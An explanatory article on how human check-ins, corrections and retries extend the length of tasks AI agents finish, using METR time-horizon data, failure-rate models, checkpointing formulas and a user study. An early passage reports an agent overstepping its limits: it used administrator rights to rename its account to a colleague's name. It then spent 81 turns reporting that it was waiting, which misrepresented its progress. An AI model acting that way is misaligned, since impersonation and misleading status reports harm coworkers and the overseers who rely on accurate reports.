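# How human check-ins and corrections extend the length of tasks AI agents can finish

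## Time horizons and the kinds of help people give agents

An AI agent is a system that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal over many steps. It might search a set of files, edit a program, run it, read the error message and edit again. Agents built on large language models can do work that would take a skilled person hours, mostly in software, but they fail more often as the task gets longer. Users usually help during the task by approving actions, reviewing drafts, pointing out mistakes, answering questions and sometimes telling the agent to start again. With that help, an agent can finish work that it would usually get wrong alone.

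There is some reason to expect such help to let agents finish much longer tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) attributes agents' weakness more to difficulty stringing many actions together than to a lack of the skill or knowledge that any single step requires. If that is right, a person who catches one error early may save hours of otherwise competent work. Measuring the gain requires a scale for task length and an account of what the person contributed.

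### Agents, turns and sessions

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, treat an agent as a language model plus a harness, the software that assembles what the model reads, runs its tool calls and tracks the state of the work. A turn is one cycle in which the model produces an action or a message and the harness returns the result. Some people instead count everything an agent does between two human messages as one turn, so it helps to check which unit a study uses. A session is one continuous exchange between a person and an agent, from the opening request until someone closes it, and can include hundreds of turns. A long project may span several sessions, with files or notes carrying the state from one to the next.

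Neither unit is a good guide to how demanding a task is. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, copy the repository and start a server. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat. It renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 98 agent actions and 22 minutes without the agent having copied the repository. Most of that length came from the failure. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish the horizon a task requires from the horizon a run realizes, because repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty.

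### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it, which does not depend on the agent's behaviour. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. One of the shortest, which takes three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. One of the eight-hour tasks is to write custom graphics-processor code that makes a tool for testing trading strategies thirty times faster. Professionals with about five years of experience made more than 800 timed attempts, and each task's length was the geometric mean of its successful times. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no timings.

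Agents then attempt the same tasks several times each, with nobody stepping in after the start, and automatic scoring marks every run as a success or a failure. For each agent the researchers fit a logistic curve to the results. Rearranged, their formula is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and the fit supplies h and β. When t equals h, the chance is one half whatever the value of β, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. Putting p at 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h divided by 4^(1/β). With β at 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of sixteen hours has an 80% horizon of four, and it finishes a 32-hour task one time in three. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between roughly 0.77 and 1. The curve summarises results without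 explaining why long tasks fail; a constant failure rate is the simplest candidate explanation.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. People often misread the horizon as an agent's running time. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because anybody could hand them out separately. METR's long tasks are coherent pieces of work, such as debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a new problem. A person who splits a batch of unrelated jobs into single jobs therefore does not extend an agent's horizon.

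The 50% figure also averages over tasks with very different success rates. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This matters for human help because retrying can be enough on the tasks with mixed results, but something else would have to change for GPT-5 to finish the tasks it always failed.

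### Current values and their warnings

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes David Rein, Cotra's colleague at METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Cotra attributes the wide interval to the small number of very long tasks, human completion times that are more often guesses, and a test suite that the model comes close to completing.

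In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, by the AI critic Marcus, gives the model's 50% horizon as sixteen hours, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives its 80% horizon as four hours. On the day it added the model, METR also posted a notice that measurements above sixteen hours on that suite are unreliable. The sixteen-hour figure is therefore best read as a sign that the model had reached the limit of what the suite can measure.

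Horizon estimates also depend on choices in the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing a statistical mistake cut recent horizons by up to 20%. The human timings are a larger source of doubt. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in them as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a sixteen-hour horizon anywhere from about 7 to 37 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of that analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single model's horizon.

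*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes 228 tasks and 26 AI models and finds that difficulty for the models hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. If a person's help multiplies an agent's horizon by ten, how large an improvement that is depends on the horizon the agent started with.

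METR has since moved to harder tasks. It published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

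Results from ordinary work are lower than the benchmark figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents working alone completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most on that work. Naam estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google.

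Part of the gap comes from how METR measures task length. It times people who are new to the project, and on a small set of METR's own code changes, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. The tasks also differ, because METR's come with clear instructions and a clear test of success, whereas a request inside a company may leave out much of what the agent needs to know. An agent has little reason to ask questions when a task is well specified, so a benchmark of such tasks probably understates how much a person's answers help.

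### What each kind of help changes

"Human in the loop" covers several activities that affect different parts of the work. For example, a person could have intervened in at least six different ways when the agent's run in the simulated company got stuck.

| Kind of help | What the person changes | What it might have been in the stuck run |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an action | Whether one proposed action goes ahead | Refusing to let the agent rename its account |
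| Reviewing a result | Whether the work so far stands and the run continues | Noticing the long wait and stopping the run |
| Correcting an error | What the agent knows about a mistake and its remedy | Pointing out that the message went to the wrong colleague, and naming the right account |
| Redirecting | The goal or the approach | Telling the agent to forget the chat and search the file server |
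| Answering a question | A gap in its information that the agent has raised | Replying when the agent asks which account is Alex Turner's |
| Ordering a retry | The number of attempts | Starting the run again with the same instructions |

At a check-in, a person inspects the agent's work and decides whether it continues. Approving and reviewing both happen at check-ins, but approval comes before an action, so it can prevent effects that are hard to undo. By the time of a review, the agent has already renamed the account, and Wang and colleagues note that restoring the agent's own earlier state would not have changed the name back.

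A review by itself gives the agent only a verdict. The person can then add a correction, which identifies an error and how to fix it, or a redirection, which changes or clarifies the goal or the approach, or can order a retry, which adds no new information. One message often does several of these. "That's the wrong account, and anyway use the file server" is both a correction and a redirection, but a study that counts messages will record it as a single intervention (any human input during a run).

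A person can help an agent without knowing more than it does. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A person reading the record carefully could in principle have caught many of these errors without outside expertise. These figures call for some caution because a language model annotated the runs. The sample also contained only failures, so it cannot show how often a reader would raise a false alarm about a run that was going well.

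### The effective horizon and the price of help

METR publishes unassisted horizons, which means the agent gets no human input after somebody sets the task. The effective horizon, H(p, m), is the longest task that a person and an agent finish together with reliability p and human time m, counted after the task is set. (Anthropic uses the similar phrase "effective task horizon".) The unassisted horizon is H(p, 0), and the gain from help is H(p, m) divided by H(p, 0).

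Both quantities in the brackets are necessary. Marcus complains that a 50% success rate has little to do with reliable performance, and the 50% horizon is a poor guide to what people can safely hand over if they need the work to be right nine times in ten. Comparing an unassisted horizon at 80% with an effective horizon at 50% would also show a gain of four to six times even if nobody had helped.

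Leaving out the human's time distorts the result more. Kwa and colleagues give GPT-2, a model from 2019, an unassisted horizon of two seconds. If a programmer dictates every step of an eight-hour task to an agent with that horizon, leaving it only fragments small enough for it to get right, the pair finishes the task and the agent's measured horizon rises to eight hours, a factor of 14,400. If the programmer keeps dictating for a month, the factor passes 300,000. The same method can produce an unlimited gain with any agent, however weak. But the programmer has spent at least eight hours on an eight-hour task, so the whole extension is the programmer's own work credited to the agent.

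Suppose another programmer gives a stronger agent the same eight-hour task, leaves it alone, then spends ten minutes reviewing the result and sends back one correction that makes the work sound. This pair also has an effective horizon of eight hours, if it can repeat this at the stated reliability. But the human time is about 2% of the task's length, or one hour for every 48 hours of work, compared with 100% or more for the person who dictates. Without m, the two pairs have the same score, and a user can't tell whether the agent saved any labour.

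The minutes of human help are hard to count accurately. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction. If the ten-minute review turns up a fault that takes the programmer three hours to fix, the human share rises from 2% to about 40%. It also matters whether the ten minutes are the total for the task or the amount for each day's work, since ten minutes a day adds up to 50 minutes over a five-day task.

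The value of human help depends on who gives it and what they change, so the time spent helping is not enough to measure it. If maintainers working on their own code really are 5 to 18 times faster than contractors, ten minutes of a maintainer's help could replace 50 minutes to three hours of contractor time, the unit METR uses to measure tasks. A maintainer who spends those ten minutes writing the difficult part of the program has done a good deal of the task, while a stranger who spends them skimming the output and clicking "approve" may have contributed nothing.

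## How checking work in stages changes the chance of finishing

How much check-ins can add depends on how an agent's chance of failure builds up over a task. The simplest account is in Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of skilled human work. Radioactive atoms decay in the same pattern, so Ord described each agent by a half-life, h, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time (its 50% horizon). The chance of finishing a task of length T is then

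p = 2^(−T/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares an agent's chance of finishing it, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day of work has a 25% chance of finishing two days of work.

An agent would behave this way if a task were a long chain of steps and failing any one of them made the whole task fail. Ord compared the formula with METR's results for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's logistic curve, which has one more parameter, though he ran no formal test. He took the fit as indirect evidence that agents are not very good at recovering from their own earlier mistakes. Under this formula, an agent that has worked soundly for thirty hours is as likely to fail in the next hour as one that has just started, which makes the effect of check-ins easy to calculate.

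### What perfect checks would do

Suppose a person divides the task into segments of length L and checks the work after each one. If the segment is correct, the agent goes on to the next; otherwise, the person restores the last verified state and has the agent try again. Assume for now that the person always judges the work correctly.

One attempt at a segment succeeds with probability 2^(−L/h), so a segment takes 2^(L/h) attempts on average, just as a coin takes two tosses on average to come up heads. The task has T/L segments, and each attempt ends in a check. The averages for the whole task are therefore

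number of checks = (T/L) × 2^(L/h)

agent work = T × 2^(L/h)

For a fixed L, the factor 2^(L/h) stays the same as the task gets longer, so the number of checks and the agent's work both grow in proportion to T. The agent's chance of finishing unassisted halves each time the task gets longer by h.

An agent with a half-life of four hours has a 2^(−10) chance, or one in 1,024, of finishing a 40-hour task alone. If a person checks its work every four hours, each of the ten segments takes two attempts on average, so finishing the task takes an average of 20 checks and 80 hours of agent work, measured by how long it would take a skilled human. For an 80-hour task, these averages double to 40 checks and 160 hours, while the agent's chance of finishing alone drops to about one in a million.

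Some projects will need more checks than average, but a person prepared to make up to 28 would see the 40-hour task finished about 96% of the time. If each check takes ten minutes, at most 4 hours 40 minutes of human time gives the agent an effective horizon of 40 hours at 95% reliability. Its unassisted horizon at that reliability is only 18 minutes, so the gain is about 135-fold. If the same procedure only has to succeed 50% of the time, 19 checks are enough, and the horizon rises tenfold, from four hours to 40.

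A comparison of three procedures for the same task shows that most of the saving comes from keeping verified work, and much less from catching failures early.

| Procedure | Average agent work | Average number of checks |
|---|---|---|
| Check only at the end; after a failure, start again from the beginning | 40,960 hours | 1,024 |
| Check every four hours; after a failure, start again from the beginning | 8,184 hours | 2,046 |
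| Check every four hours; after a failure, redo only that segment | 80 hours | 20 |

Stopping a failed run at the next check cuts the agent's work by a factor of five. Keeping the segments that have already passed cuts it by another factor of about a hundred.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The result depends on five assumptions: failures occur throughout the work, a check reveals them, the person can restore the earlier state, the agent then continues as well as before, and checking takes less effort than doing the work. The first is the most disputed, and most of the evidence concerns it, so it is covered last.

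Checking work in stages helps less the more often reviewers miss errors. METR's tasks have an automatic test at the end but none partway through, so a reviewer at hour 12 of a 40-hour task has to judge an unfinished program. The program may run correctly and still have a design that can't support the remaining 28 hours of work. Automatic tests may miss problems even in finished work. METR reports that agents' performance drops substantially when it scores their work as a whole instead of by algorithm. A person who relied on tests alone would probably pass some segments that a careful reader would reject, and every later segment would then build on the error.

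**The earlier state can be restored.** This is easy when the work is in files and somebody saved a copy at each check. It is harder when the agent has sent an email, made a payment or, as in Wang and colleagues' example, renamed an account. A person who can't restore the earlier state has to repair the damage or start again, and the table gives an idea of how much work starting again can take.

If the failure rate is constant, a restored agent by definition carries on as well as before. But hour 37 of a project may be harder than hour one, because the agent has to stay consistent with more earlier work. A restored agent may also have lost its notes on why it made certain choices. If it keeps a record of the failed attempt, though, it may do better the next time. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs and found that newer models were much more able to adapt to mistakes, while older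 ones tended to repeat actions that had not worked. They also found that agents still struggled without clear feedback, which much unfinished work lacks.

**When checking saves time.** Under these formulas, the person saves time only if the average check takes less than L × 2^(−L/h). In the example, that is two hours, or half the time needed to do a four-hour segment by hand. This limit assumes that the reviewer works at the pace of METR's contractors. A maintainer who is 5 to 18 times faster could do the whole 40-hour task in roughly two to eight hours, and would have to finish each check in less than about 7 to 24 minutes to save any time. A better agent may not reduce human time in proportion to the drop in interventions. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of time horizons, expects that an agent needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so that each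 intervention takes more labour.

### Do failures occur throughout the work?

The constant-rate model can be tested without check-ins. If failures arrive at a steady rate, every agent's 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times its 50% horizon. When Ord wrote, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a ratio of 0.25, which he considered close enough given the noise in the data. The ratios of several later models are further from 0.32.

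| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | h | 0.32 h | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (original task suite) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 h | 4 h | 0.25 |

The Mythos figures are at the limit of what METR's task suite can measure, so they are only weak evidence for the model. The 80% value for Opus 4.6 is back-calculated from a noise-corrected figure in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*.

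If the failure rate is constant, Opus 4.5's 50% horizon implies a half-life of 4.8 hours, but its 80% horizon implies one of 1.4 hours. The discrepancy matters for planning check-ins because a four-hour segment would take fewer than two attempts on average with the longer half-life and about seven with the shorter.

Part of the shortfall probably comes from how METR estimates the horizons. It fits one two-parameter curve to tasks of every length, so it cautions that the 80% horizon is not fully independent of the 50% one. Failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, giving a ratio of a little over 0.2. A separate correction for errors in the human timings gives a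 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of 0.17. Both ratios are closer to Ord's prediction but still below it.

Hamilton (2026) tried a model in which the failure rate can change as a task goes on. The Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times, can be written as

p = 2^(−(T/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's formula. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls over time, so an agent that gets through the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every model, between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the most capable ones, and 0.37 for the people who attempted METR's tasks. Hamilton suggests that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later.

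Ord changed his mind in response, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he accepts that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate, because every model's k was significantly below 1. Agents would then do better than he first thought on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. With k at 0.6, the agent in the example would finish the 40-hour task alone about 6% of the time instead of 0.1%. If it also kept its lower failure rate after each restoration, it would finish in about 53 hours of work with checks every four hours, instead of 80. Check-ins would still help a great deal, though less than they would with a constant failure rate.

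The Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well. Hamilton found that each fitted better for seven models. Their predictions differ most for very short and very long tasks, and the data are weakest for the long ones. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its newer suite, and used estimates for the rest.

### The same curve from a mixture of tasks

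A falling curve of this kind can appear even if the failure rate is constant within each task. Ord noted in a 2025 footnote that tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty, and that averaging over easy and hard tasks can make the failure rate appear to decline.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of 16 hours on the easier half of its tasks and one hour on the harder half. Its overall 50% horizon is about three hours and its 80% horizon is about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. It also finishes about 14% of 30-hour tasks, whereas a single half-life of three hours would predict 0.1%. Both the low ratio and the higher-than-predicted success on long tasks come from mixing two constant failure rates. The agent usually fails early on hard tasks, so nearly all the long runs that survive are on easy ones.

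Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this is always possible for METR's logistic curve when its slope β is 1 or less, as it is for most recent models on the newer suite. The curve alone can't establish that the failure rate falls within a task, however good the data, so Hamilton and Ord conclude more than their evidence supports.

Repeated runs of the same task give more information about whether an agent's failure rate changes as it works. If the rate is constant, the chance that two separate runs of a task with length T and half-life h both succeed is 2^(−T/h) × 2^(−T/h), which equals the chance of one success on a task twice as long. This is true for any half-life, so it also holds on average across tasks, provided that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. If double successes are less common than single successes at twice the length, this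 suggests that the failure rate falls during a task, and if they are more common, that it rises.

In METR's data, Zhao found no model whose repeated runs clearly indicated a falling rate. In the older data release, the runs indicated a rising rate for each of the five strongest models. The evidence was weaker in the newer release, where three of five models showed a rising rate when Zhao used only pairs of runs launched at different times, and none of ten did in an analysis restricted to tasks with measured human times. Zhao's paper is a preprint, and AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding, though Zhao reports personally checking the results. The method also assumes that a short task behaves like the start of a longer one, which can't be confirmed from METR's data because no task appears at more than one length.

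I would not rely on the rising rate, but its possible causes matter because they affect how much a check would help. Errors might compound during a run, with an agent making further mistakes because it works from its own flawed output. A check that restores a clean state would then help more than the constant-rate calculation implies. Alternatively, an hour of work in a long task might be harder for agents than an hour in a short one, and a restored agent would still face the same difficult hours. Zhao suggests running agents repeatedly on the same task cut off at several lengths, which could distinguish these explanations.

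It is also unclear how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, modeled each task as having its own difficulty. For a model that a METR researcher took to be Claude Opus 4.5, this gave an 80% horizon of around 110 minutes for a task of typical difficulty for its length and about five minutes for a task drawn at random. METR's own figure was 42 minutes. The 110 minutes is roughly a third of METR's 50% horizon for Opus 4.5, close to what a constant failure rate predicts, though the comparison mixes two methods. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons for random tasks about twice as long as METR's, so Moss's five minutes may be much too low.

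### When part of the work is beyond the agent

The mixture becomes a serious problem for check-ins in the extreme case, where an agent always completes some pieces of work and never completes others. Two agents might each succeed on half of all four-hour segments, one because it has an even chance on every attempt at every segment, and the other because it always completes half of the segments and always fails on the rest. Without check-ins, each agent finishes a ten-segment project one time in 1,024, and single runs would not show which agent is which.

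With perfect checks, the agent that fails at random finishes the project after 80 hours of work on average. The other agent still finishes only one project in 1,024, because a single segment it can't do stops it. The person finds the failure, restores the earlier state and has the agent try again, but it fails in the same place.

Real agents fall somewhere between the two. In their reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were either all successes or all failures. Only about 60% would be if runs were independent and a task's length determined the chance of success. Much of the apparent chance in a 50% horizon therefore comes from which task the agent gets.

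A task may still be possible for an agent that fails it every time over a few runs. An agent with a 10% chance of success will fail eight times in a row 43% of the time. With perfect checks, it would succeed after ten attempts on average, though this would take many reviews. METR's data include too few runs of each task to show how many of the seemingly impossible tasks have a small chance of success like this.

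GPT-5 always failed on about a third of the tasks near its horizon. As a rough illustration, suppose those tasks really were impossible for it, and the ten segments of a project were drawn independently from tasks like these. The chance that the agent could do all ten would be (2/3)^10, or 1.7%, and no number of perfect checks with plain retries could raise the success rate above that. But the segments of one project probably resemble each other. If the impossible segments all fell in the same third of projects, the other two-thirds could be finished with checks. The ceiling could therefore be anywhere from 1.7% to 67%, depending on how the impossible segments cluster. Shorter segments might raise it if the agent can do the pieces of a job it can't do whole, but if the obstacle is a single indivisible step, the person has to supply something new or do that step.

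## How often to check and where to place the checks

If an agent's failures happen by chance, and a person can catch them and restore the work, the person still has to choose how long the agent works between checks. Frequent checks take up the reviewer's time even when the work is sound, while infrequent ones let the agent spend hours building on an error. The best interval depends on what the person wants to save, such as the reviewer's time or the agent's.

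### Fewest checks, least reviewing or shortest wait

Suppose again that an agent with a half-life of four hours is working on a 40-hour task, with a reviewer who catches every error. If each check takes 6 minutes to open the work and remember what it is for, plus 10% of the segment's length to read it, checking a four-hour segment takes 30 minutes.

From the formula for perfect checks, the average number of checks is

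(40/L) × 2^(L/4)

Making segments longer reduces their number but increases the attempts each one takes. As the segment length L grows, the number of segments falls at a proportional rate of 1/L, and the average number of attempts per segment rises at a proportional rate of (ln 2)/4. The number of checks is smallest where these rates are equal, at L = 4/ln 2, or about 5.8 hours. The task then has about seven segments, each takes 2.7 attempts on average, and the person makes about 19 checks.

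The time spent reviewing is the number of checks multiplied by the length of each, which is 0.1 + 0.1L hours:

(40/L) × 2^(L/4) × (0.1 + 0.1L) = 4 × 2^(L/4) × (1 + 1/L)

The falling factor is now 1 + 1/L, which shrinks at a proportional rate of 1/(L² + L). The minimum is where L² + L = 4/ln 2, so L is 1.95 hours. With two-hour segments, the person makes 28 checks of 18 minutes each, or about 8.5 hours of review.

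Someone waiting for the result also cares how long the agent takes. If the agent works at human pace and stops during each check, the total time is

40 × 2^(L/4) × (1.1 + 0.1/L)

The same method gives 11L² + L = 4/ln 2, so the shortest total comes with segments of about 41 minutes.

| Segment length | Average number of checks | Length of one check | Review time | Agent work | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
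| 15 min | 167 | 7.5 min | 20.9 h | 41.8 h | 62.7 h |
| 40 min | 67 | 10 min | 11.2 h | 44.9 h | 56.1 h |
| 2 h | 28 | 18 min | 8.5 h | 56.6 h | 65.1 h |
| 4 h | 20 | 30 min | 10.0 h | 80.0 h | 90.0 h |
| 5.7 h | 19 | 40 min | 12.7 h | 107.7 h | 120.3 h |

The segment length that requires the fewest checks differs from the one that requires the least reviewing time, because the reviewer has to read the agent's work. If every check took a flat 6 minutes, making the fewest checks would save the most time. But when a segment fails, the reviewer has to read its replacement too. With 5.7-hour segments, the agent produces almost 108 hours of work for a 40-hour task, all of which someone has to read.

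Even the shortest total, 56 hours, is longer than the 40 hours a skilled person would need alone. At human pace, this agent saves labour (11 hours of reviewing instead of 40 hours of work) but delivers the result later. Agents are usually several times faster than people, though. If this one worked ten times as fast, the shortest total would be just under 14 hours, with segments of about an hour and a half. Segments of that length would also cost the least if an hour's worth of the agent's work costs a tenth as much as an hour of the reviewer's time.

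The interval does not have to be exact. Reviewing takes no more than ten hours for any segment length between one and four hours, so a rough estimate of the half-life may be enough. The two half-lives implied by Claude Opus 4.5's horizons, 1.4 and 4.8 hours, give best intervals of 1.0 and 2.2 hours. If the person plans for the longer half-life and the shorter one is right, reviewing takes about 17 hours instead of 13. With the opposite mistake, it takes 9.2 hours instead of 8.0. So when the half-life is uncertain, it seems better to check a little too often than too rarely.

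### Why silent errors call for shorter intervals than crashes

Engineers who run large computers have worked on a similar problem for decades. A long program on a supercomputer regularly saves its state, called a checkpoint, so that a crash destroys only the work done since the last save. Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, derive the standard rule by adding up the two ways of wasting time. If a save takes time C and the program works for time W between saves, saving wastes a fraction C/W. Crashes occur once every μ hours on average and tend to strike halfway through a segment, so each one destroys W/2 of work, and crashes waste a fraction W/(2μ). The sum is smallest when the two kinds of waste are equal, which happens at

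W = √(2μC)

This is the Young/Daly formula, after papers by J. W. Young in 1974 and J. T. Daly in 2006. *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) gives Young's period, including the save itself, as √(2Cμ) + C, and Daly's as √(2C(μ + D + R)) + C, where D is the downtime after a crash and R is the time to reload the saved state.

Young's and Daly's formulas give similar results when recovery is quick. A half-life of four hours corresponds to a mean time between failures of 4/ln 2, or 5.8 hours. If each save takes 6 minutes, Young's formula gives 64 minutes of work between saves. If downtime and reloading together take 15 minutes, Daly's gives 66 minutes.

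Both formulas assume that a crash announces itself. A silent error, such as a corrupted number in memory, lets the program carry on with bad data until a verification finds it. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues consider a program that verifies its state, at a cost V, just before each save. An error anywhere in the segment then wastes the whole segment instead of half of it, so the waste from errors doubles to W/μ. The best interval becomes

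W = √(μ(V + C))

If each stop takes the same total time, this interval is shorter than the crash interval by a factor of √2. When verifying and saving together take 6 minutes, the interval is 46 minutes, close to the 41 minutes calculated for the agent with a human reviewer. Most of an agent's errors are silent in this sense, as when an agent enters the wrong travel dates and goes on to book the hotel.

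Late discovery alone doesn't call for a shorter interval, though. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) analyses errors that are discovered after a delay unrelated to the schedule of saves. Young's formula still holds approximately if that delay is short compared with the time between errors. The delay adds the same loss to every error however often work is saved, so it gives no reason to prefer one interval over another. The interval has to be shorter when the check itself finds the error, because a longer segment then means a longer wait for discovery. If an automatic test flags a certain kind of mistake within minutes, the reviewer doesn't need to check more often to catch it.

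On a supercomputer, saving a program's progress can take longer than checking it, and Bautista-Gomez and colleagues show that adding two checks between saves is worthwhile if each takes no more than a third as long as a save. With an agent working on files, saving a copy usually takes seconds and a person's review takes minutes, so it makes sense to save after every step and review only now and then. A reviewer who finds an error can then look back through the saved steps to find where it began, and keep everything before it.

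### A model of confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model around this kind of search. They first watched eight people use three existing agents for five tasks, such as planning a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the result. In one common error, the agent's list of actions included "click July 4th" while the screenshot showed July 9th.

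Most participants dealt with errors the same way. They compared the final screen with what they had expected (confirmation), and if it looked wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake (diagnosis). They then told the agent how to fix it (correction) and waited while the agent repeated the work from that step onward (redo). Of 40 trials, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction. In two trials, participants repaired the file themselves because the errors were minor.

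The model divides a task into N steps and gives each step its own chance of being right. After a wrong step, everything that follows counts as wrong until somebody corrects it. Suppose the person has verified the work up to step i and will check next after step j. If each kind of activity takes the same time at every step, the expected time still to come is

E(i, j) = c + P × V(j) + Σ F(m) × [(m − i)g + x + (j − m + 1)r + V(m − 1)]

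where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j.

- c is the time to confirm the state at step j, and P is the chance that all the steps since i are right.
- V(j) is the expected time from step j to the end, using the best schedule from there.
- F(m) is the chance that the first error is at step m.
- g is the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, x is the time to explain the fix, and r is the time the agent takes to redo one step.

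If every step is correct, the person only has to confirm the work and move on. If the first error is at step m, the person inspects m − i steps, explains the fix and waits for the agent to redo j − m + 1 steps. Only the work before step m then counts as verified. The best schedule comes from starting at the last step, where a check is compulsory, and working backwards, choosing the j with the smallest E(i, j) at each point.

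Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with five steps whose chances of being right are 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Confirming a state, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. They leave out x because every error needs a correction whatever the schedule. From the end of step four, the expected time is

V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4))

because there is one confirmation and a 15% chance of one inspection, one redo and a return to the same position. This gives V(4) = 1.53. Working back to the start, the best plan is to check after step two and again after step five. If the first check shows that step one was right but step two was wrong, the next check moves to step three.

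The plan adds an average of 7.5 units to the agent's first run through the steps, compared with 9.0 for checking after every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. The first check comes early because the first two steps are the least reliable. In a separate simulation of 16 steps with a weak stretch in the middle, the best schedule placed its checks closest together in that stretch.

The best number of checks falls quickly as agents improve. Zhou and colleagues simulated a 16-step image-editing task. The best schedule had a check after nearly every step when each step was at most 70% reliable, but only a final check when each step was 99% reliable. The recursion gives a corrected step the same chance of failing as before, so it includes the time spent explaining a fix but not the benefit of the explanation.

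### What the study of 48 people measured

Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedules with 48 people from a university community. The participants supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played the cooking game Overcooked, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a check only at the end, and the error was in the same position both times. Each person also did one trial without an error.

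Trials took 265 seconds on average with a final check only and 229 seconds with intermediate checks, a saving of 13.54%. The saving was 17% for shopping, 16% for Overcooked and 7% for image editing. Intermediate checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Afterwards, 39 of the 48 participants (81%) said they preferred intermediate checks and seven preferred a single check at the end.

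Most of the time saved was probably waiting time. Diagnosis took an average of about 22 seconds per trial, so the reported 17% reduction saved roughly four seconds, and participants spent more time on confirmation. The other large reduction, 22%, was in the time the agent spent redoing work. A person who would otherwise sit and watch benefits from a shorter wait, but someone who does other work while the agent runs might gain little or even lose time. In the terms of the 40-hour example, the experiment provides much stronger evidence about total time than about reviewing time.

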